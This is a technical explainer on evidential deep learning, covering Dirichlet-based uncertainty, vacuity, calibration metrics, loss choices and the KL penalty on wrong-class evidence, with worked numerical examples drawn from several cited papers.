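# Evidential deep learning: how a neural network predicts its own uncertainty, and what penalties on evidence do to its calibration

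## Two kinds of uncertainty and the Dirichlet distribution

Evidential deep learning trains a neural network to predict its own uncertainty. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class. An evidential classifier outputs a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over those class probabilities. The wider this distribution is, the more values of the class probabilities are plausible. The method needs only one network and one forward pass (one run of the network on the input), whereas older methods need several networks or passes.

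Two approaches of this type appeared in 2018. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales) proposed Prior Networks, and *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir) proposed the method that gave the field its name.

### What a softmax output leaves out

A neural classifier first computes one real number per class, the logit zₖ. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

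pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. Suppose half the people who label a certain scrawl read it as a 1 and half as a 7. The correct output for such scrawls is 0.5 for each digit, because it gives the lowest average loss. But the network might also output the same probabilities for a Greek letter, because no training example constrained its output on Greek letters. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) make this point in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, using two overlapping clusters. A uniform prediction is appropriate both for a point in the overlap and for a point about which the model has learned nothing, so the prediction alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

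An unfamiliar input also does not reliably make a network less confident. Sensoy and colleagues showed LeNet, a small image classifier, a handwritten 1 rotated in steps. The network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probability for these wrong answers.

The two sources of doubt are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, remains however much training data there is, because the same input can have different labels. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink as training data grow. The terms are older than machine learning. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), they first referred to two notions of probability, a stable frequency and a degree of belief, and only later to two parts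 of a model's total uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the recent interest in the distinction with practical applications and their safety requirements. The distinction matters in practice because collecting more labelled Greek letters would help with the letter, while more copies of the ambiguous scrawl would only confirm that it is ambiguous.

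Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. If the classifier also received a recording of the pen strokes, some of the scrawls would no longer be ambiguous, and uncertainty that had seemed irreducible would turn out to come from missing information.

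### Estimating model uncertainty with many networks

The established way to measure model uncertainty is to ask how much different plausible models disagree. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights w and uses the training data D to update it to a posterior. Its prediction averages over that posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The factor p(y | x, w) represents the data noise, and p(w | D) represents the model uncertainty. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it with samples. One common approximation learns a mean and a variance for every weight. This doubles the number of parameters, and each prediction still takes several passes through the network with different sampled weights.

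Monte Carlo dropout is a simpler method based on dropout, which sets a random fraction of a network's hidden units to zero during training. The user leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the same input many times, and takes the spread of the outputs as an estimate of uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than usual, but prediction needs one pass through the network for each sample. A deep ensemble trains several networks, commonly five, from different random starting weights. Five networks need five times the computation and memory of one.

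Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout and the usual Bayesian approximations stay close to a single solution and tend to underestimate model uncertainty, whereas the members of an ensemble settle on distinct solutions. Benchmark results have made ensembles the standard for comparison, although their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. Evidential networks are appealing because they might provide similar information with only one model.

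### The Dirichlet distribution

For classification the second-order distribution is nearly always a Dirichlet. It assigns a density to every vector of K probabilities that sum to 1. With three classes these vectors fill a triangle, whose corners are the fully certain predictions and whose centre is the vector (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The density has one positive parameter αₖ for each class:

D(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) × Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

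where B(α) is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. If every αₖ equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat: every probability vector is equally likely. The sum of the parameters is the Dirichlet strength S, and the mean probability of class k is αₖ / S. The variance of that probability is m(1 − m) / (S + 1), with m for the mean, so a larger S gives a more concentrated distribution around the same centre.

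The parameters behave like counts. Suppose a three-sided die has unknown bias and we start with the flat Dirichlet(1,1,1). Under Bayes' rule, each roll adds 1 to the parameter of the side that came up, so after 49 rolls of each side the distribution is Dirichlet(50,50,50). The best guess for each side's probability is still one third, but the standard deviation around that guess has fallen from 0.24 to 0.04.

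An ordinary softmax network discards this difference. Malinin and Gales show that if αₖ = exp(zₖ), the softmax output is the mean of the Dirichlet. Three logits of 0 then correspond to Dirichlet(1,1,1) and three logits of 3.91 to Dirichlet(50,50,50), but the softmax probabilities are the same. Cross-entropy depends only on those probabilities, so ordinary training does not determine S, and a Dirichlet network needs a different loss.

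The intended result has three typical shapes:

- For a clear input, the density gathers tightly in one corner of the triangle.
- For an ambiguous but familiar input, it gathers tightly between the competing classes.
- For an unfamiliar input, it spreads over the whole triangle.

Ulmer and colleagues tried this on measurements of three species of iris, comparing a Dirichlet network with a 50-member ensemble and with 50 dropout passes. On a flower in the overlap between two species, the Dirichlet network placed its density between those two, and so did most of the ensemble and dropout predictions. On a point far from any training flower, the ensemble and dropout still gave two of the species higher probability, while the Dirichlet was almost flat. Their illustration uses three test points, and they warn in the survey that these shapes are ideals that ordinary training does not encourage.

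### Belief masses and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues arrived at the Dirichlet through evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The theory assigns belief to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. Belief mass on the set "1 or 7" supports that pair without favouring either digit, and mass on the set of all ten digits means "I do not know". Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, developed from the late 1990s, has a simpler form for problems with several classes. It keeps a belief mass bₖ for each single class and one uncertainty mass u for the whole set. Ten classes then need 11 numbers, whereas the full theory allows a mass on each of 1,023 non-empty sets.

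These masses translate directly into a Dirichlet. Let eₖ ≥ 0 be the evidence for class k, and set αₖ = eₖ + 1. Then

S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S, and u + Σₖ bₖ = 1.

The uncertainty mass u is also called vacuity. With no evidence, S equals K and u is 1. As evidence accumulates, u falls towards 0, whichever classes the evidence favours. The mean probability αₖ / S equals bₖ + u/K, so the prediction splits the uncommitted mass u evenly among the classes.

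Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. A belief of 0.8 in one class and none in the others leaves an uncertainty of u = 0.2. The strength is then 10 / 0.2 = 50, the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the Dirichlet has parameters (41, 1, …, 1). Its mean probability for that class is 41 / 50 = 0.82.

In the die example, evidence was a count of rolls. In evidential deep learning, it is a non-negative number that the neural network outputs for each class. This number is not a count of observations, and how closely it tracks the amount of relevant training data depends on the training.

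### Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty

Four quantities summarise a predicted Dirichlet. Ulmer and colleagues derive the closed forms for all but vacuity. These closed forms use the natural logarithm and the digamma function ψ, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

- **Total entropy** = −Σₖ (αₖ/S) ln(αₖ/S). This is the entropy of the mean prediction, and it rises with either kind of uncertainty.
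- **Expected entropy** = Σₖ (αₖ/S) [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]. This is the average entropy of the probability vectors under the Dirichlet, and serves as the measure of data noise.
- **Mutual information** = total entropy − expected entropy. It is the amount that seeing the true label would reveal about the class probabilities, and serves as a measure of model uncertainty.
- **Vacuity** = K / S, a second measure of model uncertainty.

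For Dirichlet(1,1,1) the mean is one third for each class, so the total entropy is ln 3 = 1.099. The expected entropy is a digamma difference, which for whole numbers reduces to a sum of reciprocals, here ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. The mutual information is the remainder, 0.265. For Dirichlet(50,50,50) the total entropy is again 1.099, but the expected entropy is 1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/150 = 1.092, so the mutual information is 0.007. The table also includes a Dirichlet of the same strength as the second, but with all its evidence supporting one class.

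| | Dirichlet(1,1,1) | Dirichlet(50,50,50) | Dirichlet(148,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0, 0, 0 | 49, 49, 49 | 147, 0, 0 |
| Mean probabilities | 0.333 each | 0.333 each | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 |
| Total entropy | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.080 |
| Expected entropy | 0.833 | 1.092 | 0.074 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Vacuity | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Total entropy does not distinguish the ignorant prediction from the ambiguous one, and vacuity does not distinguish the ambiguous prediction from the confident one. Telling all three apart requires at least two of these measures.

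With no evidence, the formula still returns an expected entropy of 0.833 as the data noise, as the first column shows. This value comes from the flat Dirichlet and contains no information about how noisy the labels are. Ulmer and colleagues report the related criticism that a model early in training should also be uncertain about how much data noise there is, so the subtraction may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty as cleanly as the formula implies.

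Authors also differ over what to call the second part. Malinin and Gales use "model uncertainty" only for doubt about the network's weights, and call uncertainty due to unfamiliar inputs "distributional uncertainty". In *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) treat an unfamiliar input as the prototypical case of epistemic uncertainty. This wider usage suits evidential networks better, because a network with one fixed set of weights has no posterior over weights. Its vacuity is a learned output. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) dispute that this output represents model uncertainty faithfully.

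### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% are right. For an evidential classifier the confidence is normally the largest mean probability αₖ / S. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions in the bin. Here is an invented classifier with 100 predictions:

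| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.08. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

Gillis and Trappenberg caution that ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins. Merging the three bins in the same table into one gives an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE falls to 0.06 even though no prediction has changed. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a classifier that assigns a probability of 10% to every digit has an ECE of zero but never distinguishes one digit from another.

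The ECE also doesn't test the strength of the Dirichlet distribution, which is the one thing an evidential network adds. It tests only the predicted probabilities, which are the distribution's mean. Dirichlet(1,1,1) and Dirichlet(50,50,50), for example, differ in strength but have the same mean, so they contribute identically to the ECE.

### Out-of-distribution detection and selective classification

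Researchers usually test the strength indirectly, using out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source unlike the training data, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. They mix these with ordinary test inputs, compute an uncertainty score for each, and check whether the unfamiliar ones score higher. They usually summarize the result with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case, here an unfamiliar input, scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three letters have vacuities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three digits have 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. The letter scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving all six vacuities would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the ranking, so a good AUROC does not show that a particular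 vacuity, such as 0.3, is meaningful.

The choice of score can change the result greatly. Malinin and Gales used handwritten digits as the familiar data and characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, as the unfamiliar data to be detected. The entropy of an ordinary network's prediction gave an AUROC of 0.988. This fell to 0.584 when they added strong random noise to the inputs in both training and testing, which made the digits themselves hard to classify. Under the same noise, their Prior Network, which had been trained with examples of unfamiliar inputs, reached 0.998 when scored by differential entropy, the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself. Scored by mutual information, the same network reached only 0.223, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both scores are meant to isolate unfamiliarity, yet they ranked the same predictions in nearly opposite orders, so an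 AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

Selective classification is a more practical test, which measures whether accuracy improves when the model declines the inputs with the highest uncertainty. In the invented example above, accuracy is 75% on all 100 predictions, 79% after declining the 20 least confident, and 84% after declining the 50 least confident. Hofman and colleagues repeat this at every rejection rate and report the area under the resulting curve. They reject by total uncertainty where a method defines it, which is sensible because an ambiguous input will produce errors however much evidence the model has. AUROC can also be used here, with the model's mistakes as the positive cases. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, evidential networks did worse at selective classification than a single ordinary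 network.

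## Building an evidential classifier: outputs and losses

An evidential classifier can keep all the hidden layers of an ordinary one. It changes only the training loss and the function that turns the logits into an output.

### From logits to a Dirichlet

Sensoy and colleagues remove the softmax and pass each logit through a function that never returns a negative number. They treat the result as the evidence eₖ for that class. Three such functions are common:

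- ReLU, max(0, z), which Sensoy and colleagues used
- softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU
- the exponential, exp(z)

Adding 1 to each eₖ gives the Dirichlet parameters, and the mean probabilities (written p̂ₖ below), belief masses and vacuity follow from these, all in one forward pass. The predicted class is the one with the most evidence. With three classes and logits of 2, −1 and 0, the three functions give:

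| Output function | Evidence | S | Mean probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Softplus | 2.13, 0.31, 0.69 | 6.13 | 0.51, 0.21, 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Exponential | 7.39, 0.37, 1.00 | 11.76 | 0.71, 0.12, 0.17 | 0.26 |

Softmax would turn the same logits into probabilities of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, which are more extreme than the evidential ones. Vacuity ranges from 0.26 to 0.60 depending on the function, although the logits are identical. A network would adapt its logits to its function during training, but an evidence of 7 can still mean different things in different networks. The choice of function also affects how well a network learns from examples for which its evidence is close to zero.

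ReLU can return exactly zero for every class, which makes all classes equally probable and leaves no predicted class. Sensoy and colleagues counted such outputs as errors when measuring accuracy. Even so, their network correctly classified 99.3% of test images on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network with the same layers. On five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network.

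### The added 1

In Sensoy and colleagues' ten-class example, evidence of 40 for one class gave a mean probability of 0.82. With 100 classes, the same evidence would give 41/140 = 0.29, because each of the 90 extra classes adds 1 to S.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, object to this dependence on the number of classes. In their example, a network with 100 classes outputs evidence of 100 for one class and none for any other, and the predicted probability is still only about 0.5. They point out that subjective logic does not require the added constant to be 1. It allows αₖ = eₖ + c for any positive c, which changes the outputs to

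p̂ₖ = (eₖ + c) / S and u = Kc / S, with S = Σₖ eₖ + Kc.

If c were 0, only the proportions of the evidence would affect the probabilities, so evidence of (4, 1, 0) and (400, 100, 0) would give the same prediction. The larger c is, the more the prediction depends on the total amount of evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore tuned c on held-out data, choosing 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

The network in the 100-class example can compensate because evidence is a learned output. To reach a probability of 0.82, it can learn to output 450 where 40 was enough with ten classes. But the constant still determines how much evidence a given confidence requires, and the data give no reason to prefer 1.

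### Three ways to score a distribution against a label

Each training example has a single label, y, but the network outputs a distribution over probability vectors. One can score the average vector against y, or score every vector against y and average the scores. Sensoy and colleagues consider one loss of the first type and two of the second.

**Marginal likelihood.** The chance of drawing label y, if one first draws a probability vector from the Dirichlet and then a label from that vector, is

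∫ p_y D(p | α) dp = α_y / S.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this chance:

L₁ = ln S − ln α_y

Statisticians know the approach as type II maximum likelihood. The result is simply the ordinary cross-entropy of the mean probability.

**Expected cross-entropy.** Here one computes −ln p_y for each probability vector and averages it over the Dirichlet. The average of p_y raised to a power t is Γ(α_y + t) Γ(S) / (Γ(α_y) Γ(S + t)), where Γ is the gamma function. The slope of this expression at t = 0 is the average of ln p_y, which equals ψ(α_y) − ψ(S), so the loss is

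L₂ = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y).

When α_y and S are whole numbers, this equals the sum 1/α_y + 1/(α_y + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1). It always exceeds L₁ because −ln is convex, which makes the average of −ln larger than −ln of the average.

**Expected squared error.** Let yₖ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The squared error of a probability vector is Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)². Its average needs only the mean of each pₖ and the mean of its square, and the latter equals the squared mean plus the variance. Hence

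L₃ = Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1).

The first sum measures how far the mean prediction is from the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet.

Suppose the true class is 1 and the network outputs α = (2, 9, 1), which is evidence of 1 for the true class and 8 for class 2. Then S = 12. The marginal-likelihood loss is ln 12 − ln 2 = 1.792, and the expected cross-entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 = 2.020. The mean probabilities are 1/6, 3/4 and 1/12, so the error part of the squared loss is 0.694 + 0.563 + 0.007 = 1.264. The variance part is 0.403 / 13 = 0.031, for a total of 1.295. The table compares these losses with those of a network that has no evidence and one that has the evidence for classes 1 and 2 swapped.

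| Loss, true class 1 | α = (9, 2, 1) | α = (1, 1, 1) | α = (2, 9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.288 | 1.099 | 1.792 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.302 | 1.500 | 2.020 |
| Expected squared error | 0.128 | 0.833 | 1.295 |

Under all three losses, the loss is lower with no evidence than with evidence for the wrong class. If the output for this image could be adjusted independently, removing the misleading evidence would therefore reduce the loss. But the network uses the same weights for every image, so misleading evidence can remain after training, and Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty against it.

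### Why Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared loss

Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions about the squared loss.

The first is that the variance term of every class is smaller than its error term. The proof relies on αₖ ≥ 1, which the added 1 guarantees. They conclude that the loss prioritizes fitting the label over narrowing the distribution. But the result compares only the terms' sizes, and training follows their gradients, so this priority is not guaranteed at every step.

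The second proposition is that the error part falls whenever evidence for the labelled class increases. The mean probability of that class rises and those of the other classes fall, so every squared difference shrinks. In the example, adding 8 units of evidence for class 1 would reduce the error part from 1.264 to 0.455.

According to the third, removing evidence for the wrong class with the largest αₖ also reduces the error part. Removing the 8 units for class 2 would reduce it to 0.375.

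The restriction to the largest wrong class is necessary. With α = (1, 20, 1) and true class 1 again, adding 10 units of evidence for class 3, the other wrong class, lowers the squared loss from 1.747 to 1.462, because this loss is lower when the misplaced probability is spread over several classes. The same change raises the marginal-likelihood loss from 3.09 to 3.47. Both this loss and the expected cross-entropy depend only on α_y and S, so evidence for any wrong class increases them.

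Both logarithmic losses therefore satisfy the second proposition and a stronger version of the third. The propositions show that the squared loss behaves sensibly, but not that it is better than the other two. Sensoy and colleagues chose it because they observed that the logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and were less stable. They left the explanation to later work.

### Evidence can grow without limit

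This may be partly due to how the losses behave once a prediction is correct. Suppose there are three classes, the label is clean (the same input always has the same label), and the network outputs evidence only for the correct class.

| Evidence for the correct class | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | 1.500 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.055 |
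| 100 | 0.0196 | 0.0197 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.00001 |

Every loss keeps falling as evidence for the correct class grows, and none reaches zero at any finite value. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) derives this for the two logarithmic losses, whose minimum lies at infinite evidence. So the data alone do not determine how much evidence a network should output for a clear image. The finite value at which training ends also depends on the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the learning rate and any restriction on the size of the weights.

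The losses differ in how much they fall as evidence keeps growing. For large S in this example, the logarithmic losses are close to 2/S and the squared loss is close to 10/S². Adding one unit of evidence to 100 lowers the marginal-likelihood loss about ten times as much as the squared loss, and adding one to 1,000 lowers it about a hundred times as much. This fits the observation that the logarithmic losses produced higher belief masses.

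None of the three losses keeps the evidence low on ambiguous inputs. Consider the scrawl that half the labellers read as a 1 and half as a 7, with only these two classes and α = (a, a). The average marginal-likelihood loss is ln 2 = 0.693 for every a, so minimizing it does not favour any particular strength. The average expected cross-entropy falls from 1 at a = 1 to 0.719 at a = 10, and approaches 0.693 as a grows. The expected squared error falls from 0.667 to 0.524 and approaches 0.5. Under the last two losses, the best output for an ambiguous input is an even split with infinite evidence on both sides. That is correct if the network has seen a great many such scrawls, but the optimum is the same if it has seen only two, one with each label.

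Chen and colleagues trace the problem in the squared loss to its variance term, which reaches zero only when the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point and becomes an ordinary point prediction, with no second-order information. They therefore drop the variance and keep only Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)². The resulting loss no longer favours infinite evidence on ambiguous inputs, but it still does for clean labels, because with a fixed c the mean probability approaches 1 only as evidence grows.

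They tested the change on CIFAR-10, using six other image collections as unfamiliar data and vacuity as the score. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking score, for which 100 is perfect. Over the six collections, the original method averaged 82.3, a version with a tuned c and no variance part averaged 83.7, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks averaged 84.5. The modified version's classification accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 88.5% for the original. Its gain in the ranking score is modest, and because it changes two things at once, the comparison does not show how much of that gain comes from dropping the variance part.

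### Plug-in losses and the place of softmax

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) generalises this simplification. A plug-in loss is any ordinary classification loss evaluated at the mean of the Dirichlet, which avoids having to average the loss over the distribution. Cross-entropy then becomes the marginal-likelihood loss L₁, and the squared error becomes L₃ without its variance term.

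They justify the replacement with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the mean prediction using its value, slope and curvature there. The slope term averages to zero because deviations from the mean cancel. The curvature term depends on the covariance of the Dirichlet, which is proportional to 1 / (S + 1). For losses with bounded curvature, the gap between the expected loss and the plug-in loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1 / (S + 1). For the squared error, the expansion has no further terms, and the curvature term is exactly the variance part of L₃.

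Cross-entropy needs a separate argument because the curvature of −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hayta and colleagues show that the gap between L₂ and L₁ is at most 1/S + 1/α_y. In the misclassified example, the bound is 0.583 and the actual gap is 2.020 − 1.792 = 0.228. The gap is 0.401 with no evidence and about 0.0001 with evidence of 100 for the correct class. The approximation is therefore good for clear, well-learned inputs and poor for inputs with little evidence, where a second-order distribution is most useful. Hayta and colleagues describe the bounds as approximations for high evidence.

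Softmax is the case of this scheme with exponential outputs and c = 0. Malinin and Gales noted this identity, and Hayta and colleagues later used it to present the softmax classifier as a member of the evidential family. The result concerns only the form of the output layer, and ordinary training still leaves S undetermined. When c = 0, K / S also does not behave like a vacuity, because it can exceed 1, the maximum for an uncertainty mass. For example, three logits of −2 give K / S = 7.4.

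With the added 1, a plug-in loss constrains S to some extent. In a three-class problem, a mean probability of 0.99 requires S to be at least 200, because the other two classes contribute at least 1 each and together make up only 1% of the total. But an even split between the three classes is possible at any S of 3 or more.

### The speech-command experiment

Hayta and colleagues compared the losses on Google Speech Commands, which contains short recordings of 30 spoken words. They trained nine variants of one small network five times each, then set aside each model's most uncertain clips until it was 99.9% accurate on the rest. They report the share of all clips that were kept and classified correctly. The table shows six of the variants, each with clips ranked both by the entropy of the mean prediction and by vacuity. The penalty is the one Sensoy and colleagues use against evidence for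 wrong classes.

| Output and loss | Accuracy on all clips (%) | Accepted and correct, by entropy (%) | Accepted and correct, by vacuity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 97.2 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy with penalty | 96.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy without penalty | 96.7 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, plug-in cross-entropy | 96.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
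| Evidential, expected squared error with penalty | 96.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Evidential, plug-in squared error | 96.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The plug-in losses did about as well as the classical losses with the penalty. The differences were around two points, while twice the standard deviation across runs was between 5 and 7 points for these four models. Hayta and colleagues see this as support for their approximation. But the plug-in models used weight decay, a standard restriction on the size of the weights, instead of the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the expected loss.

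The cross-entropy losses allow a closer comparison, because one classical model, like the plug-in model, had weight decay and no penalty. Ranked by vacuity, the classical model accepted and correctly classified only 47.1% of clips, against 83.6% for the plug-in model. This gap is surprisingly large because the two losses nearly agree at high evidence. It is possibly so large because the small difference between the losses is the only part of the classical loss that depends on S when the mean is held fixed. This difference adds little to the loss, but its effect on S may become large over 200 epochs.

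In the four models that did well by vacuity, entropy gave almost exactly the same result. Vacuity is meant to carry information that the mean probabilities lack, but here it added almost nothing. This makes sense if nearly all the evidence is for one class, since S and the largest mean probability then determine each other. Chen and colleagues found the same for the original method on CIFAR-10. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the largest mean probability scored 82.30 and vacuity 82.32. Vacuity did help in the final version of their own method, which also omits the penalty. There it scored 89.9, compared with 87.8 for the largest mean probability.

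An ordinary softmax network, with no evidential training, gave the best result in the comparison when its predictions were ranked by entropy. But all the test clips came from the same source as the training clips, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs, where an evidential network should have its main advantage.

### Choosing a loss

The squared loss never exceeds 2, which matters more as the task gets harder. If a three-class network has evidence of 10 for a wrong class and none for the others, the loss is 1.59. Raising that evidence to 1,000 increases the loss only to 1.99. For the same evidence, the marginal-likelihood loss rises from 2.57 to 6.91, and it has no upper limit.

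The gradients differ even more. At the output with evidence of 1,000 for a wrong class, adding one unit of evidence for the correct class lowers the expected cross-entropy by 1.00 and the marginal-likelihood loss by 0.69, but the squared loss by only 0.004. A network trained with the squared loss therefore learns very little from its most confident mistakes. This slows learning when the labels are correct, but it can be useful when the apparent mistakes are labelling errors, because one wrong label then has little influence.

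In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) report that a network with ReLU outputs and the squared loss reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. This was nearly 40 points below an ordinary softmax network. Networks with ReLU outputs and either of the two logarithmic losses were 10 to 20 points below softmax. ReLU accounts for part of the shortfall in all three cases. On MNIST, with exponential outputs, the squared loss still gave lower accuracy than the other two, with or without a penalty. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the squared loss's bounded range.

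The choice between the two logarithmic losses is harder to settle. Pandey and Yu argue for the marginal likelihood because of how the losses treat a wrong class with very large evidence. With exponential outputs, they find that the gradient for that class approaches 1 under the marginal-likelihood loss, as it does in an ordinary classifier, and 0 under the expected cross-entropy. The second limit appears to be a mistake. The gradient under the expected cross-entropy is eₖ ψ′(S), where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. For large S, ψ′(S) is close to 1/S, so the gradient also approaches 1. With three classes and evidence of 1,000 for one wrong class, the gradient is 0.997 under the marginal likelihood and 0.998 under the expected cross-entropy, so the two losses correct this kind of error equally well.

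Better reasons to prefer the marginal likelihood are that it needs no digamma functions, existing cross-entropy code can compute it, and it does not favour infinite evidence for ambiguous inputs. Pandey and colleagues use it as their default because it trains stably and has a clearer probabilistic meaning, and they leave a fuller comparison with the expected cross-entropy to later work. The expected cross-entropy has the advantage of influencing S directly, but at a given mean it only ever raises S. The speech-command results suggest that this loss should be used only with a penalty if vacuity is the score of interest.

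The squared loss remains common, partly because it came with the original method. For example, *Deep Evidential Classification on a Toy Example*, a tutorial for the TorchUncertainty software library, trains an MNIST classifier with the expected squared error and a penalty. This works well for ten easily separated digits, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that one of the logarithmic losses is better for tasks with a hundred or more classes.

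## Penalising evidence for the wrong classes

With any of these losses, training removes misleading evidence only if doing so lowers the total loss over the training set. Sensoy and colleagues describe a case where it may not. Many handwritten zeros contain a large circular pattern, so a network may learn to output evidence for 0 whenever the pattern appears. Some sixes contain the pattern too. Weakening the link between the pattern and the digit 0 would reduce the loss on those sixes but increase it on the zeros. If such sixes are rare, the total loss would rise.

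Suppose, for example, that there are three classes and the pattern appears in 99 images of zeros and one image of a six. The pattern adds the same evidence e for 0 to all 100 images, and the six also has evidence of 10 for its own class. The total marginal-likelihood loss is then lowest when e is about 206, and the network classifies the six as a 0 with a vacuity of only 0.014.

Sensoy and colleagues accept some misleading evidence as long as the correct class has more. They add a penalty to the loss that is meant to shrink the total evidence to zero when the network cannot classify an input correctly, which makes the vacuity 1.

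### How the penalty works

The penalty compares the misleading part of the prediction with a state of complete ignorance. For each training example:

1. Set the Dirichlet parameter of the labelled class to 1 and leave the others as they are. This removes the evidence for the correct class. Call the result α̃ and its sum S̃.
2. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this Dirichlet from the uniform one, in which every parameter is 1. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical.
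3. Multiply the divergence by the penalty weight λ and add it to the loss.

The divergence has a closed form:

KL = ln [Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Πₖ Γ(α̃ₖ))] + Σₖ (α̃ₖ − 1) [ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃)]

In the earlier misclassified example, α = (2, 9, 1) and the true class is 1. Step 1 gives α̃ = (1, 9, 1), so S̃ = 11. The first term is ln(10! / (2! × 8!)) = ln 45 = 3.807. Only class 2 contributes to the second term, which is 8 × [ψ(9) − ψ(11)] = −8 × (1/9 + 1/10) = −1.689. The penalty is 3.807 − 1.689 = 2.118.

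If the network had output α = (9, 2, 1) instead, step 1 would give (1, 2, 1) and the penalty would be ln 3 − 5/6 = 0.265. The prediction is correct, but it includes one unit of evidence for class 2. Without that unit the penalty would be zero, however much evidence the network had for class 1.

At full weight, the penalty raises the loss on the misclassified example from 1.295, the expected squared error alone, to 3.413. The loss for an output with no evidence stays at 0.833, so its advantage over the confidently wrong output grows from 0.46 to 2.58.

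Sensoy and colleagues increase λ gradually, setting it to min(1, t/10) in epoch t. The penalty would add 0.21 to the misclassified example's loss in the first epoch, 1.06 in the fifth and 2.12 from the tenth onwards. Early in training, the network misclassifies many examples that it could later learn to classify correctly. A strong penalty at that stage could push its outputs for these examples to the uniform Dirichlet too soon. The gradual increase gives the network time to find better weights first.

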